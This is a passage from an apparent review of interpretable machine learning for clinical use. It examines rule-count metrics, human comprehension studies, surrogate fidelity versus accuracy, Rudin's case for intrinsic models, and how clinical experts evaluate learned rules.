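Vilone and Longo ran the broadest test of rule counts, though on data that had nothing to do with patient care. They trained neural networks on 15 public data sets, with between about 12,000 and 581,000 cases each. The tasks included predicting income, recognizing letters and telling whether a room is occupied. They then applied five methods that extract global rules from a trained network:

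- C4.5Rule-PANE labels real and artificial cases with the network's predictions and runs a standard rule learner on them.
- TREPAN grows a decision tree by querying the network, up to a size limit.
- REFNE looks for combinations of values that always get the same prediction, and allows at most three conditions because its designers thought people could not understand longer rules.
- RxREN and RxNCM drop the inputs that the network hardly needs and find a range of values for each remaining input, one input at a time.

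They scored each rule set on eight metrics. Four describe its form: number of rules, average rule length, overlap, and the share of possible outcomes that at least one rule predicts. The other four are completeness (the share of cases covered), correctness (the share classified correctly), fidelity to the network, and robustness to small changes in the input.

The rule sets ranged from a single rule to 150,534. REFNE on the chess data found no acceptable rule at all, which on a pure count would make it the simplest explanation in the study. Some of the other results show how little a count means by itself:

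| Data set | Method | Rules | Average length | Cases covered | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter recognition | RxREN | 1 | 1.0 | 100% | 4.0% |
| Letter recognition | REFNE | 538 | 3.0 | 0.15% | 0.08% |
| Letter recognition | C4.5Rule-PANE | 13,826 | 15.2 | 100% | 69.0% |
| Bank marketing | RxREN | 2 | 1.0 | 100% | 11.2% |
| Bank marketing | TREPAN | 2 | 1.0 | 100% | 92.7% |
| Income | TREPAN | 9 | 4.6 | 100% | 81.0% |
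| Income | C4.5Rule-PANE | 1,152 | 16.5 | 100% | 81.1% |
| Credit card default | RxREN | 1 | 1.0 | 100% | 77.9% |

The alphabet has 26 letters, so a single rule that gives the same letter for every image is right about 4% of the time. The 13,826 rules are much more accurate, but the data set has only 20,000 images, or fewer than two per rule. A reader could not learn anything general from these rules, and reading them all would mean going through about 210,000 conditions.

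On the bank data, RxREN and TREPAN each produced two rules with one condition, so both size measures give them the same score. But both of RxREN's rules covered every customer and predicted the same outcome, which was wrong for almost nine in ten. The one rule for credit card default is 78% accurate, but it also predicts a single outcome for everybody, like predicting "no deterioration" for every patient on a ward.

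In the income data, a set of 1,152 rules was barely more accurate than a set of nine. The larger set matched the network's output on 98% of cases, against 90% for the smaller one, so a committee auditing the network would have some reason to want it, though a doctor would not.

Vilone and Longo used a Friedman test to look for an overall winner. For each data set, the test ranks the *k* = 5 methods on each of the *n* = 8 metrics and adds up each method's ranks to a total *S_j*. The statistic is

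$$\chi^2 = \frac{12}{nk(k+1)} \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_j^2 - 3n(k+1)$$

The test statistic is zero when all methods have the same total and grows as the totals move apart. Only the credit card data gave a result below the usual 5% level (p = 0.033), with REFNE apparently doing worst. But with 15 tests, the chance of at least one such result would be about 54% even if the methods did not differ at all. Vilone and Longo also report a statistic of −1414 for a test across all data sets, which must be an error because the statistic cannot be negative.

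The methods differed considerably, even though none won overall. C4.5Rule-PANE had the highest fidelity on all 15 data sets, but it usually produced a great many very long rules. Adding up ranks on metrics that conflict tends to produce a tie. A hospital that cares more about some metrics than others should look at those separately.

Vilone and Longo also call the number of rules their most informative metric because its values varied most. But a count that can reach 150,534 will vary more than a proportion between 0 and 1. The meaning of a rule count depends on coverage and correctness, so any table of rule counts should include both.

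### Do people find fewer rules easier?

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, recruited 600 people online to test how well people follow rule sets of two, six or ten lines. The rules described which meals or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Each question gave a few facts about an alien, a set of rules and a recommendation, and participants decided whether the recommendation followed from the rules. The team excluded people who failed the practice questions and analyzed the answers of the remaining 452.

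Each extra line added 3.8 seconds to the time people took to answer correctly in the meal version and 3.3 seconds in the medicine version, so a correct answer took about half a minute longer with ten lines than with two. People also rated the longer sets as worse. Their accuracy fell only slightly, though the drop was statistically significant in the medicine version.

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger experiment by the same group, in which 367 of 900 recruits passed the practice questions. It added two tasks: working out the recommendation from the rules, and judging whether the answer would change if one fact about the alien changed. An extra line added only about one second to response time. The effect on time was statistically significant in only one of the two versions, and the paper's text and results table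 differ on which one. The size of the rule set had no significant effect on accuracy.

Two experiments by one group, with similar participants and materials, differ by a factor of three in their estimates of how much reading time each line adds. It is believable that more lines take longer to read, but neither estimate is reliable enough to predict reading time on a ward from a rule count.

Other features of the explanation slowed people down more than its length did. In the larger experiment, each new concept, meaning a name that one line defines and other lines use, added about six seconds. For example, a rule set might begin with "shock means lactate above 2.5 and pressure below 100". People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the definition each time instead. They therefore answered faster with fewer, longer lines than with more, shorter ones, which is a problem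 for treating short rules as the goal. Doctors may react differently, since they already know what shock is.

The type of question mattered even more. In the experiment on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to judge the effect of a changed fact than to work out the recommendation, and they made more mistakes. Eight extra lines added less than ten seconds. A doctor who wonders whether a patient would still be high risk with a normal lactate is asking this harder kind of question.

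The finding that size hardly affects accuracy warrants caution. The team told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty would slow them down rather than cause errors, and it kept only people who could already do the task. No set had more than ten lines, whereas researchers have asked clinicians to review sets of 46 and 180 rules. Lage and colleagues also cite a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people reproduced a model's house price predictions less accurately when the explanation was longer.

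The format of an explanation can matter as much as its length. Narayanan and colleagues summarize a credit-scoring experiment by Huysmans and colleagues (2011) in which people preferred decision tables to other kinds of model and answered more accurately with them. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* reports a newer trial in which 22 clinicians diagnosed lung disease with a conversational AI system. The format was associated with the time taken, mental load and trust. Decision trees gave the lowest mental load and flowcharts the highest, although the two look much alike. The clinicians trusted highlighted text the most. The trial found no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy, but with so few clinicians it could easily have missed one.

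Staff may have to apply a rule from memory, so a comparison should also cover how easily they learn and remember it. *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping* compares a fast-and-frugal tree (one that allows a decision after almost every question) with a complete tree and a table of risk points. It is designed to measure how many practice trials people need, how many errors they make in applying the model, and how well they remember it afterwards.

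### Longer rules can be more convincing

People can apply a rule correctly without believing it, and Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) distinguish the two in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*. They call a model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, and more justifiable if it conflicts less with what the user already knows. By plausibility they mean how likely a user is to accept the model as an explanation. If plausibility instead means agreement with expert knowledge, it is closer to what they call justifiability.

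A model that always predicts the most common outcome is easy to understand but convinces hardly anyone. Similarly, a model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones is very short, but no weather forecaster would accept it.

In one study of whether people prefer short rules, 390 people made nearly 3,000 judgments of rules in four subject areas. There was no evidence that they preferred shorter rules, and in two of the four areas they preferred longer ones. The participants were members of the public, and the preference for longer rules was weak, so the study is better evidence against a general preference for short rules than for a general preference for long ones.

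One explanation they discuss is the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed description as more probable than a more general one that covers it. For example, the rule for high lactate and low blood pressure is right for 60 of the 80 patients it covers. Adding "AND more than 22 breaths a minute" might leave 40 patients, of whom 30 deteriorate. The precision would still be 75%, and the rule would cover half as many patients. But a doctor may well trust the longer rule more, because it reads more like a textbook description of septic shock.

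A hospital that picks the rules its doctors like best could be making a dangerous mistake, because those rules may persuade the doctors too easily. Lage and colleagues cite a study of clinical decision support by Bussone and colleagues (2015), in which very detailed explanations raised users' trust but also made them rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none, avoided the over-reliance but lowered trust.

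Size also ignores what the conditions mean. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a position paper on comprehensible models by Freitas, which points out several drawbacks of using size as the only measure. Their review gives some supporting evidence, such as Pazzani and colleagues' finding that experts were more willing to accept rules in which a variable always pushes the prediction in the expected direction. By that standard, a three-condition rule in which risk rises with lactate is better than a two-condition rule in which risk falls with lactate, unless the data reveal a real exception.

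A count also treats all conditions as equally easy to check. In an earlier paper that Vilone and Longo cite, Freitas noted the cost of obtaining each value. A patient's sex is known on arrival, while a laboratory result may take an hour and a scan much longer. Two rules with two conditions each can therefore take very different amounts of time and effort to apply. Some thresholds are also harder to understand than others. The 2024 paper on CREP gives the example of a loan rule that divides applicants at an amount of 10,841.5, a figure that readers could not easily explain. A lactate threshold of 2.37 would be just as puzzling, while a doctor would probably recognize a round number from a guideline.

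Counting is still useful when two rule sets cover the same patients, make the same predictions and use the same kinds of conditions, because the one with fewer conditions takes less time to read. But methods nearly always differ in these respects, which makes the count unreliable.

### Triage rules written by language models

*Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems* (Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues, 2026) shows how confusing the number of rules can be as a measure of simplicity. The researchers asked eight language models to write rules for sorting COVID-19 patients into red, amber, green or uncertain, and compared the results with PiMS, a rule set that senior clinicians had written by hand and two hospitals had used. They tried six prompt styles, ran each ten times, and applied the rules to 3,277 assessments of 109 patients.

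The paper measures interpretability by the number of rule blocks in the code. PiMS has 41. The method section treats simpler rule sets as easier to interpret, so a lower number should be better. But the results section describes models that wrote fewer blocks as having "lower interpretability" and counts it as an improvement that Claude 4 Sonnet wrote more.

The study's reported accuracy is agreement with PiMS, which is a form of fidelity, since PiMS itself can be wrong about a patient. Judged by this agreement, the number of blocks does not seem to be even a sign of quality.

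| Rule set | Median rule blocks | Median decision points | Best average agreement with PiMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiMS | 41 | 44 | |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 25 | 58% |
| Gemini | 5 | 14 | 71% |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 29 | 82% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 27 | 46 | 71% |

Grok-4 came closest to the clinicians' decisions with a median of six blocks, while Claude 4 Sonnet wrote more than four times as many and agreed less often. The comparison is rough because the medians cover all six prompt styles and the agreement figures cover only the best one. All of these models are more than a year old, and current ones may do better.

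Decision points are words such as IF, AND and ELSE in the code. GPT-4o's typical rule set has a tenth as many blocks as PiMS's but more than half as many decision points, which suggests that GPT-4o packed many conditions into each block. The three versions of the hospital's tree differ in the same way.

The number of rules clinicians write would be a poor target to match. Sivasothy and colleagues note that clinicians tend to write rules for rare but critical situations, which language models are more likely to miss. Such a rule lengthens the set and changes few predictions, but it may be the one that matters most to a particular patient.

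The team also inspected the rules by hand and found errors that counting rules would not detect. PiMS puts patients in amber unless a rule moves them elsewhere, but the language models used "uncertain" as the default. Because the default applies to every patient no other rule covers, this error can misclassify a large share of the assessments without changing the number of rules.

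## Accuracy and fidelity: what a simpler explanation gives up

A hospital that wants a short, readable explanation can use an intrinsically interpretable model, which may predict less accurately than a black box, or keep the black box and add a post-hoc explanation, which may misdescribe the model. Papers sometimes use "accuracy" for both predictive performance and fidelity to the model, as with the triage rules whose reported accuracy was agreement with the clinicians' own rule set.

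### Two losses, two formulas

Let $y_i$ be what happened to patient *i*, $f(x_i)$ the black box's prediction from that patient's data, and $g(x_i)$ the prediction that follows from the explanation. For *N* patients,

$$\text{accuracy of } f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i] \qquad \text{fidelity of } g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[g(x_i) = f(x_i)]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. Lost accuracy is the accuracy of the black box minus that of the intrinsic model on the same patients. Lost fidelity is one minus the fidelity. The outcomes $y_i$ do not appear in the second formula, so an explanation can have perfect fidelity to a model that is wrong about everyone.

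The same rule learner can produce an intrinsic model, by training on the patients' outcomes, or a surrogate, by training on the black box's predictions. Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski (2024) make this distinction in *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model*. They note that researchers usually compare the error rates of the surrogate and the black box, and less often check whether the two agree case by case. Equal error rates are weak evidence of agreement, because two models that are each wrong about 10% of patients could be wrong about different patients, and would then disagree on 20%.

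SHAP doesn't fit the fidelity formula well, because it makes no prediction of its own. Markus and colleagues split fidelity into soundness (the explanation is true of the model) and completeness (it gives enough information to compute the model's output). A doctor can't work out from one patient's SHAP values what the model would predict if that patient's lactate fell to 2. An anchor is nearly sound where it applies, but it gives no information about patients who don't meet its conditions.

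### How wrong a surrogate can be

Suppose there are two outcomes, the model errs on a share *e* of patients, and the surrogate disagrees with the model on a share *d*. The surrogate is wrong about a patient in two cases: the model is wrong and the surrogate agrees with it, or the model is right and the surrogate disagrees. If the model is wrong and the surrogate disagrees, the surrogate is right, because there are only two possible answers. Writing *b* for the share of patients in that last group,

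$$\text{error of } g = (e - b) + (d - b) = e + d - 2b.$$

Since *b* cannot be below zero or above the smaller of *e* and *d*,

$$|e - d| \;\le\; \text{error of } g \;\le\; e + d.$$

A surrogate with 95% fidelity to a model with 92% accuracy can have an accuracy anywhere from 87% to 97%. Among 1,000 patients, the model misclassifies 80 and the surrogate disagrees with it on 50. If none of the disagreements fall on the model's mistakes, the surrogate misclassifies 130 patients. If all 50 do, it misclassifies only 30. If they fall at random, about four correct a mistake and the surrogate misclassifies about 122.

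The surrogate is more accurate than the black-box model when the model is wrong in more than half of the cases where the two disagree. A hospital that finds this on new patients should probably replace the model with the surrogate.

With three or more outcomes, such as red, amber and green, the upper and lower limits still hold, but the exact formula fails because the surrogate can disagree with a wrong prediction and also be wrong.

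### The one patient in twenty

At 95% fidelity, the explanation contradicts the model's prediction for one patient in 20, and these patients may not be spread evenly. Suppose the model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate, and the surrogate tree flags 60 of those and ten others. The two disagree on 50 patients, so fidelity is 95%. But fidelity is only 60% among the 100 patients who set off an alert, and doctors mostly read explanations after an alert.

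The invented 71-year-old woman could be one of the other 40. Her doctor would see a risk of 0.62 next to a path through the tree that ends in "no deterioration". Nothing on the screen would show which is right, because fidelity does not measure that. If the doctor believed the tree when the model was right, the explanation would do harm. The software could hide explanations that contradict the prediction, but then 40% of the alerts would have no explanation.

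Kozielski and colleagues mention Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, as a way to compare decisions. In this example, the expected agreement by chance is 84.4%, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.844) / (1 − 0.844), or 0.68. A surrogate that flagged nobody would have 90% fidelity and a kappa of zero. The same problem arises with METABRIC, the breast cancer data in the worked comparison.

### Rudin's case for intrinsic models

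*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument against explaining black boxes. Rudin argues that when decisions deeply affect people's lives, developers should instead build models that people can read.

Her first premise is that explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who cannot tell when it is wrong cannot trust it or the model.

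This is convincing for surrogates of the whole model, but an explanation can also be incomplete without being wrong. *Reliable XAI Explanations in Sudden Cardiac Death Prediction for Chagas Cardiomyopathy* (Peixoto Chagas et al., 2026) uses boosted trees, which can be rewritten as logical formulas. A solver can then search for a set of the patient's values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other values are. The resulting rule has no exceptions, whereas Anchors requires only 95% precision on sampled patients. But the rule doesn't cover patients without those values, and it may need many conditions.

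Software can run the surrogate and the model on the same patient and show whether their predictions agree, so the doctor doesn't have to guess whether the patient is in the tenth of cases where they differ. This doesn't show whether they agree for the same reasons.

Rudin's second premise is that an explanation can match a model's predictions and still use different variables. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict re-arrest. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on things correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. A hospital could make the same mistake with creatinine and urea, which both rise when the kidneys fail. A surrogate could use urea where the model uses creatinine and agree with it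 on nearly every patient. But bleeding in the gut raises urea much more than creatinine, so the explanation would mislead for patients with that condition.

As a partial remedy, Kozielski and colleagues rank the black box's variables by importance and give that ranking to the rule learner, so that its rules use the variables the model relies on. They tested the method on 30 data sets. The ranking comes from a post-hoc method, however, so any error in it carries over into the rules.

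Rudin also argues that users cannot easily combine a black box's output with facts that are not in the data. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and she suspects that many judges do not know this. They could learn it from a published list of inputs, so the example is an argument against secrecy more than against complexity. It is harder to decide how much to raise a patient's predicted risk when the patient can no longer move an arm and the model does not use that fact. A doctor can do this more sensibly with a points score, which shows how much each of the other factors contributes.

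Complicated models also leave more room for error in data entry. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, and if staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. For the 60 factors in the Zurich system, the figure is 45%. But 45 of those 60 are laboratory and blood gas results, which hospitals can usually transfer automatically, so this argument against complicated models is weaker in intensive care than in court.

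The most important premise is that readable models need not predict worse. Rudin makes this claim most strongly for structured data with meaningful variables, which covers most hospital records, but she extends it to image recognition. In her work on New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set, and the team gained more by reading the results and repairing the data. She also cites a three-rule list that predicts re-arrest about as well as COMPAS. That comparison is not very informative, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that it would be readable if it were not secret. A 2018 credit-scoring competition is better evidence, because the organizers asked for black boxes with explanations and an additive model did equally well.

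Rudin explains why this might be common using the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose accuracy is close to the best. Because data are finite, the set is often large, and a large set probably includes a readable model. She offers this as a likely explanation, not a proof. It could fail with more patients, because chance differences between models shrink and a readable model has to be truly about as good to stay in the set.

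Finding that model can be hard. Rudin describes algorithms that minimize

$$\text{share of training patients misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules},$$

where λ is the price of a rule. With λ = 0.01 and 1,000 patients, the algorithm adds a rule only if it corrects at least ten more predictions than it spoils. An exact search can take impractically long, although one such algorithm solved the re-arrest problem in under a minute.

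Rudin proposes that regulators ban black boxes for some high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. She also proposes, more mildly, that anyone who introduces a black box be required to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, expresses doubt that a black box is ever necessary for such decisions.

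Markus and colleagues offer a different reply. Explanations take time to design and read, and a black box that has proved itself in practice may not need them. Rudin would object that tests on past patients can miss a flaw. She cites a neural network that read the word "portable" on chest X-rays, where the word identified the type of machine and not the disease. But she concedes that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this flaw.

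### How large the accuracy gap is now

Three 2026 papers compared logistic regression with XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree method, on hospital data. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* used a small public sample of eICU, a US intensive care database, to predict death in hospital. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* used MIMIC-IV, a large database from one Boston hospital. The other six rows come from *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction*. The last column shows the best foundation model, TabDPT, combined with that paper's own method for looking up relevant past patients.

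| Data and outcome | Logistic regression | XGBoost | XGBoost's lead | Foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU sample, death | 0.823 (0.752–0.886) | 0.855 (0.796–0.906) | +0.032 | |
| MIMIC-IV, readmission | 0.675 (0.669–0.680) | 0.696 (0.691–0.701) | +0.021 | |
| SUPPORT2, seriously ill inpatients | 0.836 ± 0.001 | 0.841 ± 0.013 | +0.005 | 0.875 |
| MIMIC-IV, sepsis | 0.886 ± 0.012 | 0.914 ± 0.007 | +0.028 | 0.925 |
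| MIMIC-IV, ventilator pneumonia | 0.752 ± 0.023 | 0.750 ± 0.018 | −0.002 | 0.802 |
| MIMIC-IV, urinary infection | 0.649 ± 0.015 | 0.639 ± 0.022 | −0.010 | 0.674 |
| eICU, sepsis | 0.940 ± 0.016 | 0.983 ± 0.001 | +0.043 | 0.990 |
| eICU, urinary infection | 0.922 ± 0.013 | 0.919 ± 0.001 | −0.003 | 0.935 |

All figures are AUROCs. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The ± figures show the spread over repeated runs, which understates the uncertainty from the limited number of patients.

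XGBoost's lead over logistic regression ranges from −0.010 to +0.043 across the eight tasks, and logistic regression was level or slightly ahead on three of them. The study in the first row is too small to show which model is better. Its sample had 191 deaths, XGBoost's lead of 0.032 is less than a third of the width of either interval, and logistic regression did slightly better on AUPRC (0.345 against 0.332). AUPRC is roughly the average precision of the alerts as the threshold drops until the model has caught everyone with the outcome.

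XGBoost's small lead over logistic regression in the readmission study is probably real, because the study tested 62,285 patients. At the thresholds the researchers chose, XGBoost found 64% of the patients who were readmitted and logistic regression found 60%, with nearly the same precision. That is about 42 more patients found per 1,000 readmissions. The paper also cites earlier studies in which LACE, a simple points score, had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.68, but it did not test LACE on the same patients.

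The largest gap is for sepsis on eICU, at 0.043 in AUROC and much more in AUPRC (0.764 against 0.577). But an AUROC of 0.98 is surprisingly high for predicting an infection. The eICU inputs include diagnoses and treatments from the first 12 hours, and the benchmark team defined sepsis partly from diagnosis codes and treatments, so some patients may already have been being treated for sepsis. The smaller lead for sepsis on MIMIC-IV is more believable, because the team left a 24-hour gap between the inputs and the prediction.

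The results partly support Rudin. On many tasks, a simple formula performs almost as well as boosted trees. The gap tends to be wider on some of the largest tables. In the same benchmark, boosted trees beat logistic regression by about 0.05 on hospital records of 101,766 diabetes admissions, but did worse than logistic regression on data from 583 liver patients. Size doesn't fully explain the gap, which was almost zero on a sepsis survival table with 110,341 rows and only four variables.

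A logistic regression isn't necessarily readable, either. The MIMIC-IV tables have about 3,400 columns, and no doctor will read that many weights. A model that fits on a page could therefore lose more accuracy than the table suggests. But the benchmark team found that the useful signal leveled off early as they added variables in order of importance, so a short model may keep much of it.

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares additive models, rule ensembles and compact rules on 40 data sets, not all of them clinical. On the 24 real-world data sets, the additive model had a mean AUROC of 0.9080, against 0.9079 for XGBoost and 0.9094 for LightGBM, another kind of boosted trees. Over all 40, RuleFit ranked lower, and the paper's own two compact models scored 0.006 to 0.014 below the leaders. The better compact model did not differ significantly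 from XGBoost after correction for multiple tests, but it scored lower on 23 of the 40 data sets and higher on 16, so calling them equal would go too far. An additive model seems to give up almost no accuracy here, while a compact set of rules gives up about 0.01 AUROC.

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that one pass of its foundation model beats tuned boosted trees on a standard benchmark of general tables. In the clinical table above, the adapted foundation model scores 0.013 to 0.050 higher than logistic regression. But the clinical benchmark also ran an older version of TabPFN without adaptation, and on urinary infections in eICU it scored 0.641, far below logistic regression's 0.922. That dataset has 655 columns and over 120,000 rows, while Prior Labs had validated the older version for up to 500 columns and 10,000 rows.

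Choosing such a model also means giving up readability. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) finds some interpretable structure inside TabPFN, but notes that most explanation work on tabular models is still post-hoc variable importance. Making the model smaller doesn't solve this. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) replaced 96% of TabPFN-3's transformer blocks with a single linear step, which lowered AUROC on intensive care data by only 0.009. The linear step and the one remaining block still have 2.4 million parameters.

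### Translating rules out of a transformer

Some researchers try to produce readable rules that match a black box's accuracy. In *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules*, Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) train a transformer that turns each patient's record into a list of 16 to 128 numbers. A decision tree on those numbers yields rules such as "the fifth number is above 0.44 and the eleventh is at most −0.21", which a doctor can't interpret. To translate a rule, the team finds the five original measurements that most influence it. They then fit a tree with at most two levels of questions to predict whether a patient meets the rule, and keep its best branch.

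They compared three kinds of rule on six data sets:

| Data set | People | Rule from the original measurements | Hidden rule | Translated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima diabetes | 768 | 0.623 | 0.610 | 0.779 |
| Cleveland heart disease | 303 | 0.675 | 0.985 | 0.717 |
| Adrenoleukodystrophy severity | 184 | 0.986 | 0.863 | 0.862 |
| Census income | 48,842 | 0.618 | 0.589 | 0.734 |
| US diabetes telephone survey | 253,680 | 0.532 | 0.549 | 0.758 |
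| Diabetes readmissions | 101,766 | 0.537 | 0.526 | 0.753 |

Each score that the paper calls AUROC is the average of a single rule's sensitivity (the share of patients with the outcome whom the rule flags) and specificity (the share without it whom the rule does not flag), which equals AUROC for a yes-or-no rule. The scores are still not comparable with the AUROC of a model that ranks every patient, because a rule that covers few patients scores low even when it is accurate. If half the patients have a disease, a rule that covers 5% of patients and is right about all of them scores only 0.55. Translated rules covered 15% to 40% of patients and hidden rules 5% to 15%, which probably accounts for part of the improvement.

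One of the six data sets is not clinical. It is used to predict whether an American earns more than $50,000 a year, and the team included it as a stand-in for the social causes of ill health. They ran no significance tests because they had so few data sets.

Translated rules beat rules from the original measurements on five of the six datasets, but some of the gains are hard to believe. A translated rule learns to imitate a hidden rule, yet on the telephone survey it scores 0.21 higher than the rule it imitates. The error bound, applied within each outcome group, implies that the two rules disagree on at least 21% of people, counting both groups equally. Some translated rules for the survey and the census score 0.94 to 0.98, although the hidden rules they imitate score 0.55 to 0.65. The team reports scoring the translated rules against the real outcomes, but these scores would make more sense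 if they measured agreement with the hidden rules.

The readmission result looks odd for a similar reason. In the retrieval benchmark, tuned boosted trees reached an AUROC of only 0.68 on a table of the same 101,766 admissions, and a short rule should not beat them by 0.07. The two teams may have defined readmission differently, since the share of patients with the outcome differs.

On heart disease, translation lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.72. The test set had about 61 patients, so the hidden rules were wrong about roughly one, and the team warns that such a good result may be partly luck. They attribute the drop to the two-condition limit, because two conditions cannot reproduce a pattern spread over many measurements.

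The example they print predicts heart disease when the maximum heart rate is above 149 and ST depression, a sign on the heart tracing that the heart muscle is short of blood, is at most 1.4. A cardiologist would expect the reverse, because patients with blocked coronary arteries tend to reach lower heart rates during exercise and show more ST depression. The team may have swapped the outcome labels.

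For cases like this, they suggest using the hidden rule to flag patients and showing the translated rule as an explanation. But by the same bound, the two rules disagree on at least 27% of patients, with both outcome groups weighted equally. For those patients, the explanation would contradict the decision to raise or not raise an alert.

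## How experts check rules, and what they found

The translated rule that predicted heart disease from a high maximum heart rate scored fairly well on patient data, but a cardiologist would doubt it immediately. Researchers who want experts to check rules this way have to decide what to show them and how to word the question. Some questions can expose an error in the data, while others only measure whether doctors like a rule.

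### Four ways of asking

Expert-verified plausibility is the share of rules that experts judge to agree with medical knowledge. If *J* experts each judge *R* rules, and $a_{rj}$ is 1 when expert *j* accepts rule *r* and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{plausibility} = \frac{1}{R\,J}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{j=1}^{J} a_{rj}$$

If two oncologists accept the same six of seven rules, the plausibility score is 86%. That score means little unless we know what question the experts answered, and researchers have mostly asked one of four questions.

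| Question | Does the expert see the prediction? | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you use this rule? | Yes | Rules that doctors would ignore | Which condition they object to |
| Is this rule reasonable? | Yes | Conditions that contradict medical knowledge | Wrong rules that sound right |
| Are patients like these at higher or lower risk than the rest? | No | Conflicts between doctors and data, including errors in the data | Mistakes that doctors and data share |
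| How clear or useful is this display? | Yes | Confusing wording and layout | Whether the content is true |

Doctors who read a finished rule can usually think of a reason why it might be true. If they estimate the risk before seeing the rule, the model has not influenced their answer, so a disagreement points to a problem with the doctor, the model, the data or the question.

Researchers can also ask experts for two judgments on each rule. Ageno, Català and Pons (2023), in *Acquisition of temporal patterns from electronic health records*, mined sequences of symptoms, diagnoses and drugs from the records of 320 patients in Catalonia with several illnesses. Three primary care physicians labeled each sequence for correctness and relevance. One relevance label, "relevant and unknown", was for patterns that might be new to medicine. The physicians agreed very little until they discussed the rules.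 They then rated 62.5% of the rules fully correct under one way of counting patients' visits and 35% under another, and gave none the label "relevant and unknown". Before the discussion, one physician had given that label to a sequence that ran from a cough through paracetamol and heart symptoms to high blood pressure. A panel that has to reach consensus may well discard the surprising patterns the label was meant for.

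Asking experts about variables can take less work than asking them about rules. For the prostate cancer model in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), clinicians named the variables that should always push the prediction in one direction when everything else stays the same. The researchers looked for places where the trained model broke this pattern, then added the pattern to training as a constraint. A model with 60 variables needs 60 such answers, however many rules it contains. The method does not suit variables like potassium, which is dangerous when too low or too high.

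### Rules that point the expected way

*Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases* (Pazzani, Mani and Shankle, 1997) used constraints of this kind to screen for early dementia. The data included each person's answers to two short memory tests, age, sex and years of education. An ordinary rule learner produced some rules with strange conditions from these data. One classified patients as normal if they had more than five years of schooling and knew neither the date nor the name of a nearby street.

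Such conditions tend to appear late in a rule. By then only a few patients still meet the earlier conditions, so a chance pattern among them can look informative. Several conditions also often fit about equally well, and the learner picks the one that fits best even if it makes no medical sense.

Pazzani and colleagues constrained the learner so that it never considered a condition that contradicted the medically expected direction of an effect. Over 50 random splits of the data, accuracy was 90.7% with the constraints and 90.6% without them. When they reversed every constraint, so that the learner had to treat old age as a sign of health, accuracy fell only to 88.1%, which suggests that accuracy alone is a weak test of whether rules make medical sense.

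Two neurologists then rated 16 rule lists of each kind from 0 to 10 for how willing they would be to follow them in screening. With the constraints, the average rating rose from 3.25 to 5.56 for the first neurologist and from 0.25 to 2.38 for the second. The first had worked on the project for about a year and knew its aim, so the second's ratings are better evidence. However, an average of 2.38 suggests that the second neurologist would hardly have used any of the constrained lists.

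The ratings correlated more strongly with the number of conditions that pointed the wrong way (absolute correlations of 0.43 and 0.62) than with the number of conditions in the list (0.21 and 0.02). This is another reason not to substitute a rule count for a doctor's opinion.

Their 2001 follow-up, *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, added data on the risk of intellectual disability. The constrained rules were at least as accurate as the others, and the experts were on average more willing to use them. So requiring rules to follow expected directions doesn't seem to reduce accuracy when several rule sets fit the data about equally well. It could reduce accuracy when the data contain a real exception, because the 1997 learner rejected any condition that contradicted the expected direction, no matter how strong the evidence for it was.

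### Expert-augmented machine learning, step by step

Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, asked clinicians about risk without showing them the model's answer, and used the replies to change the model. The method has five steps:

1. RuleFit proposes the rules. The team trained it to predict death in hospital from 17 variables, using MIMIC-II, an early edition of the Boston intensive care database with 24,508 cases. It kept 126 of about 2,000 candidate rules.
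2. Clinicians judge the patients each rule describes. A web page showed the typical value and range of each variable for these patients, above the same figures for all patients. Fifteen clinicians chose one of five answers, from "highly decrease" to "highly increase", for how belonging to the group affects the risk of death. They did not see the actual death rate.
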